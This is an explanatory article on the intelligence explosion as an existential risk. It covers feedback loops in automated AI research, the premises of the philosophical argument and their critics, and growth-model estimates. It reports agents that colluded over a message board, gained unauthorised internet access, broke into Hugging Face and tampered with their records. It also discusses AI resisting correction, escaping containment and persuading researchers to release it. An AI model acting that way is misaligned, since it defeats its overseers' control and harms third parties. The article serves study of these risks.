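# The intelligence explosion as an existential risk, and how the behaviour of developers and states changes that risk

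## What an intelligence explosion is and whose behaviour matters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that begins when AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration that compresses years of progress "into months or less", a break with the fast but fairly steady progress of recent years. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. The group judged that no explosion had begun by September 2026 because AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to set one off, although the newest systems were probably getting close.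 Some researchers fear that an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction, while many others reject the idea of such an explosion altogether.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Good also wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

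Good's version of the intelligence explosion begins with a machine that beats people at everything. The modern version requires only AI systems that are good at AI research. Chan and colleagues think this research may well be automated before most other work. It takes place almost entirely on computers and often has clear measures of success, and the companies that do it know their own workflows well and would gain a large advantage over rivals by automating them. An explosion could therefore start while AI systems are still worse than people at many other things.

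### The feedback loop

The loop operates within frontier developers, the companies that build AI systems at or near the most capable level. Each employs thousands of researchers at most, and AI systems already do part of their work. As that part grows, copies of an AI system make up more of the research workforce. The size of the workforce then depends on compute, the computing hardware and running time that developers need to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas.

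Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI system with an expert's skill would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It is also only a headcount, and many of these researchers might duplicate one another's work.

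This workforce then produces a better AI system. If the new system needs less compute to do the same work, the same hardware can run more copies of it, and if it is more capable, each copy gets more done. Either improvement makes the workforce that builds the next system more productive, and the cycle repeats. Older technologies have also helped to improve themselves, as when better chips run better software for designing chips, but people still did much of the work. With AI, the human share could shrink towards nothing, so each improvement would speed up a growing share of the process.

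The loop may not speed up. Suppose the automated workforce has just doubled its output. If the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much research as the last one, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow even though AI is building better AI. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and the one after that sooner still. Economists call this balance the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it slows. Other constraints also limit the pace. Experiments need compute and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are.

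Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors that do the same in turn, is different from an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even when people still do almost all of the work, and when the gains "quickly fizzle out" or only multiply the speed of progress by some fixed amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for a system that can develop its own successor with full autonomy, which it describes as possible but "not inevitable". Under either definition, recursive self-improvement is a mechanism that might lead to an explosion, so evidence of the mechanism is only weak evidence of an explosion. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, makes the same point about experiments, noting that gains over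 a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the self-improvement loop can run through a whole research organisation, including its AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres. The term "self-improvement" is misleading because it suggests a lone program rewriting its own code. People's behaviour matters because those inside the loop can slow it down, redirect it or leave it.

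### Software and hardware

A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. In a hardware-driven one, AI also improves the design and production of chips, so each round of improvement adds compute. The two differ most in pace, because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas improved chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for that reason, though they expect hardware advances would make an explosion more likely.

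A software loop would also be harder for outsiders to see than the construction of new chip factories and data centres, which are large, slow projects that involve many firms. The loop could run mostly inside one company, on machines the company already has, since developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Governments might then learn late, or only from the company itself, that progress had begun to accelerate.

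### From acceleration to catastrophe

Faster progress could bring medical cures years sooner, and it is not in itself a disaster. The worry is what it might lead to, such as superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Good's early name for such a system was an "ultraintelligent machine".

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, which appears in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Extinction is the clearest case, but a future in which people survive and permanently lose any say over the AI systems that run their world could also qualify.

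Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend, and it can arise without anyone wanting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, gives the example of an AI agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed there.

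Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The report limits its discussion to cases where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. The failures seen so far were not of this kind, but some were serious. In an incident that Chan and colleagues describe, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but a person could also direct an AI system to escape oversight, or societies could come to rely on AI for so many decisions that humans lose control without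 any system resisting them.

An explosion would add to these dangers mainly by leaving less time to deal with them. Ord expects it to speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. It would also bring larger jumps from one system to the next, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems, and a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that, even without misalignment, a state or company that went through an explosion first might turn a modest lead over its rivals into a decisive one.

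Losing control of AI does not require an intelligence explosion, though. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk grows whenever companies delegate research, review and decisions to AI agents whose alignment they cannot guarantee, however fast AI progresses.

### Why the risk depends on behaviour

The risk from an intelligence explosion depends on human behaviour, because people build the technology and choose how to use it. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes this kind of risk as endogenous, because it grows out of the incentives and conflicts of human institutions, whereas an exogenous shock strikes them from outside. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, loss of control can occur only if AI systems are capable of undermining human control, they have a tendency to do so, and people have deployed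 them where they have the opportunity. Developers influence the second condition through training, and the third depends on what access and permissions people decide to give the systems.

Two companies with the same AI system could therefore run very different risks. One might keep people in charge of choosing experiments, reviewing code and approving each new training run. The other might hand these tasks to AI agents because people are slow. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If removing people eliminated all of that waiting, the same work would take about a fifth of the time, but the company would also lose the oversight those people provided.

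Good behaviour can reduce the risk only so far. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a multi-round survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts expected all 24 to be less severe if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Even then, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. The survey covered AI in general, not an intelligence explosion, so it is better evidence that precautions would reduce the risk from an explosion than of how much they would reduce it.

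### The actors and three features of their behaviour

Frontier developers have the most direct influence, since they decide how much research to automate and what safeguards to apply. Their staff carry out those decisions and are often the first to see what a new system can do. Investors supply the money. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier companies are spending a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Governments can demand information, set limits and negotiate with other governments, but they also compete with one another. Academic researchers test the companies' claims and advise officials, and the public can press companies and governments to act.

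*Attention* is whether these actors notice the risk. Jack Clark told Axios that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about recursive self-improvement before they began hearing about it in earnest (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). By late September the subject had reached heads of state, who issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, responded in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) by calling for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

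*Incentives* are what an actor gains or loses by moving fast or slowly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes strong incentives to build powerful AI one of six premises in an argument for existential catastrophe, and treats the number of actors as a separate risk factor. Incentives can push actors to move fast even when everyone has noticed the risk. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warned that any developer that continued while the others paused could take the lead. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

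*Attitudes* are how actors view the risk and their rivals. Two people can pay equal attention to a warning and draw opposite conclusions. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in Scientific American, responded to Anthropic's essay by saying the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Attitudes to rivals matter because a developer that regards its competitors as reckless may decide it is safest to stay ahead of them, while one that trusts them has more reason to agree to a pause.

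Incentives and attitudes also affect each other. *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain developers or give them incentives from outside, from intrinsic ones, which encourage them to want to build beneficial AI. In an earlier 2016 working paper version, Baum argued that the success of extrinsic measures can depend on intrinsic ones. For instance, engineers may evade a rule they think is pointless but follow it if they share its purpose.

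### The kinds of evidence

Since no intelligence explosion has happened, the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument bears on whether the loop is possible and whether it would end badly. Growth models use past data on research effort and AI progress to estimate whether the loop would speed up or fade. Controlled tests measure how well AI systems perform research tasks, often in comparison with human experts. Internal records from AI companies show how much real research AI systems have taken over, although the companies choose most of what they publish.

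Evidence about the actors comes from other sources. Game theory is used to predict what rivals would do if they pursued their own advantage under stated assumptions, and experiments and simulations show how far players in a race behave that way. Surveys and interviews record attitudes, which may differ from conduct. Studies of past warnings help show whether attention to a danger reduces it or draws more competitors towards the technology. The record of what companies and governments have done shows how far they act on their stated concerns when that means giving something up.

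## The philosophical argument and its critics

The case that an intelligence explosion could end in catastrophe joins two lines of thought. One is Good's idea that machines could design ever better machines. The other concerns what such machines would do and whether people could stop them. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will come to match human experts at designing AI systems.
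2. Soon afterwards, some AI systems will surpass every human expert.
3. Each generation of these systems will build a better one, until superintelligence exists.
4. This will happen too fast for rivals and institutions to keep pace.
5. A superintelligent system could have goals that conflict with human survival or control, and would have reasons to gain power.
6. People will fail to prevent or correct the harm before it becomes permanent.

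Each step depends on the ones before it, so doubts about them compound. If each had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. Refuting one step would rule out this route to losing control of AI, but people could still lose control of it without an intelligence explosion.

### Premise 1: AI systems will match people at designing AI

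The most careful version of the argument's opening steps is in *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers offers two reasons to think people can build AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same much faster.

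Several thinkers have resisted this conclusion. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce, and John Searle argues that even a faithful simulation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers answers Penrose that an artificial system could use the same quantum processes. He replies to Searle that the argument for an intelligence explosion concerns only what a system can do, so a machine with no inner life could still set one off if it designed better machines.

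These disputes matter less now than they did in 2010, when Chalmers wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. AI systems already do much of the coding and some of the research at the companies that build them, and people now disagree mostly about which parts of that research AI will master. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. AI research includes both, since a computer can check whether new code trains a model faster, but deciding which problem deserves a year's work takes judgement.

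Chan and colleagues report early signs that AI systems can acquire some of this judgement. In some situations, the systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Premise 2: AI systems will surpass people

Chalmers argues that whether AI goes on to surpass people depends on how the first human-level system is built. Some methods are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to get a more intelligent system. Machine learning is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, but brain simulation by itself is not, since a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. A sceptic could reply that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. Chalmers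 finds that unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk that people overestimate the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein, who are very close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI system might take decades to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein's about a month later. Observers would see a sudden jump even if progress had been steady.

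François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects the idea of such a scale. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that a brain's intelligence depends on its body, environment and culture, and is specialised for the problems they pose. A human brain in the body of an octopus, for example, might not survive more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. He also argued that most human ability comes from language, books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

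Chalmers had already answered part of this objection, because his argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only one ability that a system can use to improve that same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. AI research is also a convenient environment for an AI system, which can test a change on a computer and quickly see the result.

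Chollet's objection is stronger outside AI research. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. Chalmers also leaves open how far other abilities would improve along with programming. An explosion could therefore produce systems that are superhuman at software but mediocre at much else.

### Premise 3: each generation will build a better one

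Chalmers identifies the proportionality thesis as the crucial assumption in his argument. It holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the newest system will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designers. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%, even if the process continues forever. AI would be improving itself in both cases, but only the steady 10% gains would produce superintelligence.

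Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but was enough for Turing to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this is far too little evidence. The example comes from the early days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that gains would stay large over many generations. He also argues that the example does not separate intelligence from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

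Thorstad argues that a claim as extraordinary as sustained explosive growth needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect gains to shrink instead. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit gains, because if engineers can't speed up a tenth of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Physical limits are another obstacle, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

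Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in ratings. But that comparison depends on the scale, because chess ratings follow the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument, too, could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

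In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) draws the opposite lesson from human evolution. He argues that large gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this version of the argument is "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that human researchers could never use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself. The history of human research might therefore lead us to underestimate what AI could do.

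Thorstad answers that ideas become harder to find because of the problem itself, no matter who is working on it. Even if that is true, an explosion could still happen if the AI workforce grew quickly enough to compensate. His objection is also stronger against some versions of the hypothesis than others. He attacks the version in which a long period of accelerating growth leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chan and colleagues' version requires only that years of progress happen within months, and they accept that progress must eventually run into physical limits. Such a burst could end well short of Chalmers's AI++ and still leave people with systems they do not know how to control.

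A system that can build a better successor might choose not to. Good (1962) noted that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle to an explosion, either because machines decline to build successors or because people decide not to build the machines. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

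### Premise 4: the process will be fast

Superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. Chalmers allows centuries for people to build AI and decades for each later step, so his conclusion could be true even if progress never accelerated to years' worth in months. Bostrom makes the case for speed in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Thorstad examines in detail. It starts from a formula:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

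Optimization power (*O*) is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance (*R*) is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. The system's intelligence (*I*) grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. People supply nearly all of the effort at first, but later the system itself supplies most of it, so *O* grows as *I* grows.

Suppose that the system supplies all of the effort, that its effort equals its intelligence (*O* = *I*), and that its intelligence first doubles in 12 months. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system then applies twice the effort, but the next doubling requires twice the gain, so every doubling takes 12 months. This is exponential growth, with the solution *I* = *I*₀e^(*t*/*R*). If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, the system has twice the effort and half the recalcitrance after the first doubling.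 It then improves four times as fast, so the next doubling takes six months. The table compares these cases with one in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings (a roughly thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| halves | 12, 6 and 3 months | just under 2 years |
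| doubles | 12, 24 and 48 months | 1,023 years |

With falling recalcitrance, the equation gives infinite intelligence after 24 months. That is impossible, so recalcitrance would have to stop falling at some point. Constant recalcitrance is the break-even case that economists describe as *r* = 1, and it need not lead to an explosion. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but the owner never suddenly becomes rich. An explosion requires falling recalcitrance or a very short doubling time.

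Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could drop once AI reaches human level, because developers might already have enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies, the system could absorb a whole library in weeks, or a single missing insight might have been holding it back. In his illustrative model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. He assumes that capacity had previously doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on each chip.

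Thorstad replies that effort was not constant. By 2014, each doubling of chip capacity took 18 times as much research as in 1971, so recalcitrance was rising. He accepts that more hardware and more reading would help, but sees no reason to think they would suddenly produce superintelligence. People already have the Library of Congress, and it has improved their abilities only to a limited extent. Developers have also already trained AI systems on much of the Internet, which has used up much of the gain that Bostrom expected from reading.

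Even a fast process might not favour a single project. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in late 2008. Hanson expects AI to speed up the whole world economy until it doubles in size every one to twelve months. As Yudkowsky describes this view, AI progress would depend on contributions from across the economy, and no single system could supply more than a tiny part of them. AI would take over work gradually, so people would have some chance to react.

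Yudkowsky replies that a self-improving system could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more hardware, without waiting for new factories. He illustrates how much such delays matter with the first nuclear reactor, started by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. At the same ratio without delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

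AI advances spread quickly, as Hanson would expect. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress became ten times faster and rivals still took four months to catch up, that gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Hanson's objection therefore depends on whether knowledge and hardware would also spread faster.

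### Premise 5: a superintelligent system could have harmful goals

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that greater intelligence does not reliably bring better values. If it did, superintelligence would be much less dangerous. Under their orthogonality thesis, a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining a machine that can work out which actions would produce the most paperclips. If engineers connected its answers to equipment that carries them out, the resulting system would pursue paperclips very effectively. Making the machine better at predicting consequences would not add human welfare to its goals.

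The instrumental convergence thesis explains why an apparently harmless goal could become dangerous. Energy, materials and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, and a system is more likely to achieve its goal if nobody changes that goal. A system might therefore seek resources and resist correction without any hostility towards people. Chalmers argues that people could not expect to survive in the long run alongside a powerful system that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Yudkowsky thinks simple instructions would not solve the problem, because human values are too complex to capture in a command such as "make humans happy".

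On a more hopeful view, drawn from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, a fully rational being would also be moral, so an explosion in intelligence might bring an explosion in morality. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously but leans towards David Hume's view that reason does not determine what anyone values. Hanson suggests that AI systems need not share human values as long as they obey the law. Chalmers replies that systems much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that their own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

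These arguments show that a highly intelligent system could have harmful goals, but not how likely that is. That depends on training, which gives developers some influence over a system's goals but no direct control. Chalmers also admits that attributing goals and desires to such systems at all may be a kind of anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky himself believes that people can build a self-improving system with good and stable goals, though with difficulty. In his view, a stronger feedback loop makes the outcome depend more on what people do.

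### Premise 6: people will fail to prevent or correct the harm

Chalmers considers containing AI by building early systems inside virtual worlds and studying them before giving them access to the real one. Perfect isolation is impossible, because observing a system lets information out, and a superintelligent system could use what it communicates to persuade researchers to release it. He still thinks the method could help with earlier systems. But containment can fail at that stage too, since the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent.

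Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from advanced AI. One is that change could outpace society's ability to steer it and adapt. In cybersecurity, AI might speed up attack and defence about equally. Biology is less balanced, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines without doing much to speed up vaccination. Models that can help create biological weapons might also arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

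An intelligence explosion could also lead to the loss of human oversight. As AI systems take over research, people have fewer opportunities to notice problems and may gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Developers do not yet know how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI, and recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system might spread beyond its developer's computers and form networks that people could not easily shut down. This is the most direct path from an intelligence explosion to extinction, but it depends on the systems having harmful goals.

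The remaining channel is the erosion of checks on power, which can happen even if AI does exactly what its owners want. Courts, legislatures, rival companies and other states can restrain a powerful actor only while that actor cannot vastly outthink them. Someone with secret access to much better AI could use it to manipulate key officials. A government that automated its main functions would need fewer people to cooperate for it to seize or keep power. States that feared falling behind might threaten or attack the leading state first. Good proposed in 1962 that there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. A single machine would remove that danger, but nobody would have comparable power to restrain whoever controlled it.

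*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly treats an AI takeover as one of several challenges that would follow if AI compressed decades of progress into years or months. Most of these challenges would not be existential. A lost war or a pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people and still leave the survivors able to recover.

Thorstad objects that the argument as a whole must show more than that AI could hack banks, manipulate voters or misfire weapons, because even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. He adds that if superintelligence does not emerge suddenly, rivals will have more time to compete with any one system, and people will have more time to learn how to control it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, however, because a hostile AI system, unlike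 a bomb, could adapt to what survivors do. People could also permanently lose control without most of them dying.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan challenge the idea that society would have so little time. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital with a highly capable AI system still has to reorganise its work, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. Chan and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They say that scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation might keep even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress, and that AI could also help with safety research.

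Slow adoption offers less protection inside an AI company, which can put a new system to work on research almost immediately. A system that has escaped human control does not have to wait for hospitals and governments to reorganise, and neither does a criminal using a stolen one. Slow institutions can also add to the danger, because many defences depend on them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform and regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

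## Growth models and estimates from past research

Bostrom had to assume how recalcitrance would change as AI improved. Economists try to estimate this from past research by comparing research effort with the progress it produced. In their models, the disputed question of whether gains would shrink depends on a few numbers, but the data on those numbers is poor.

### The standard model

Most recent models of a software intelligence explosion adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in the economy as a whole. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software quality (*A*) improves at this rate:

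**Rate of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Researchers usually measure software quality by how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance, so quality doubles when the compute requirement halves. *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress extra researchers add at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time software quality doubles.

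While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, AI systems supply the labour. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many copies, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the formula gives:

**Percentage growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)**

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates only when *r* is above 1. *r* is also the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, quality doubles twice, and if *r* is 0.5, effort has to double twice to double quality once.

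### A worked example

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so that *r* is about 1.39. Since λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The next two would take 3.4 and 2.6 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

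If λ is only 0.47 and β stays the same, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes about 45% longer than the last, and the ninth alone takes seven and a half years. The table compares these two cases with the break-even one. AI does all the research in each of them.

| Returns to research effort | First three doublings | Time for nine doublings | Pace of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
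| *r* = 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
| *r* = 1 | 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5 months | 3.4 years | the starting pace |
| *r* = 0.47 | 4.5, 6.5 and 9.5 months | 23 years | 3% of the starting pace |

The example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump from replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI ones. But it also covers only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 simulation by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more compute. If that is right and compute stops growing, software progress at ten times the current pace would make overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

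### Where the estimates come from

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this kind of model to fully automated AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stayed the same. The worked example uses averages of later estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI.

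Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with the growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values on both sides of 1, so the data there fits either an explosion or a fade.

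The estimates of λ are hard to take literally. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, whereas Jones assumed that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone. But the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, not how quickly. If both exponents in the worked example were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

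Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without counting papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, these figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. This is below the threshold, whereas the estimate from counting papers is above it, though both methods are reasonable.

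The true value could be lower than the estimates based on papers. Researchers made these discoveries while compute was growing rapidly, and some of the discoveries are useful only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but smaller gains in small ones. Some of the estimated return to research may therefore be a return to compute, and that part would disappear if compute stopped growing.

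The value of *r* could also be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better ways to use tools. They may also overstate how fast research effort grew. Ideas spread between fields and from universities to companies, and Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research. If counting this wider research showed that effort grew more slowly for the same progress, *r* would rise.

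Detailed records of software progress are rare, though Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that computer chess is an exception. For the three fields in their study, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* casts doubt on that assumption, at least for language models. Several measures of capability began rising faster in 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The speed-up may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

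Jones's model may also be the wrong starting point. Economists often support it with evidence that improving a given product takes ever more research. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that businesses can respond by switching to new products that are easier to improve. Diminishing returns within each product would then be weak evidence about the economy as a whole. The post suggests that researchers who study AI risk may have relied on Jones's model partly because Jones shares their interests.

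### Compute for experiments

The standard model has only one input, labour, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and its supply would stay roughly fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If that means a 1% increase in labour alone adds only a third of 1% to total research input, *r* falls to a third of its previous value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and the worked example then follows the bottom row of the table.

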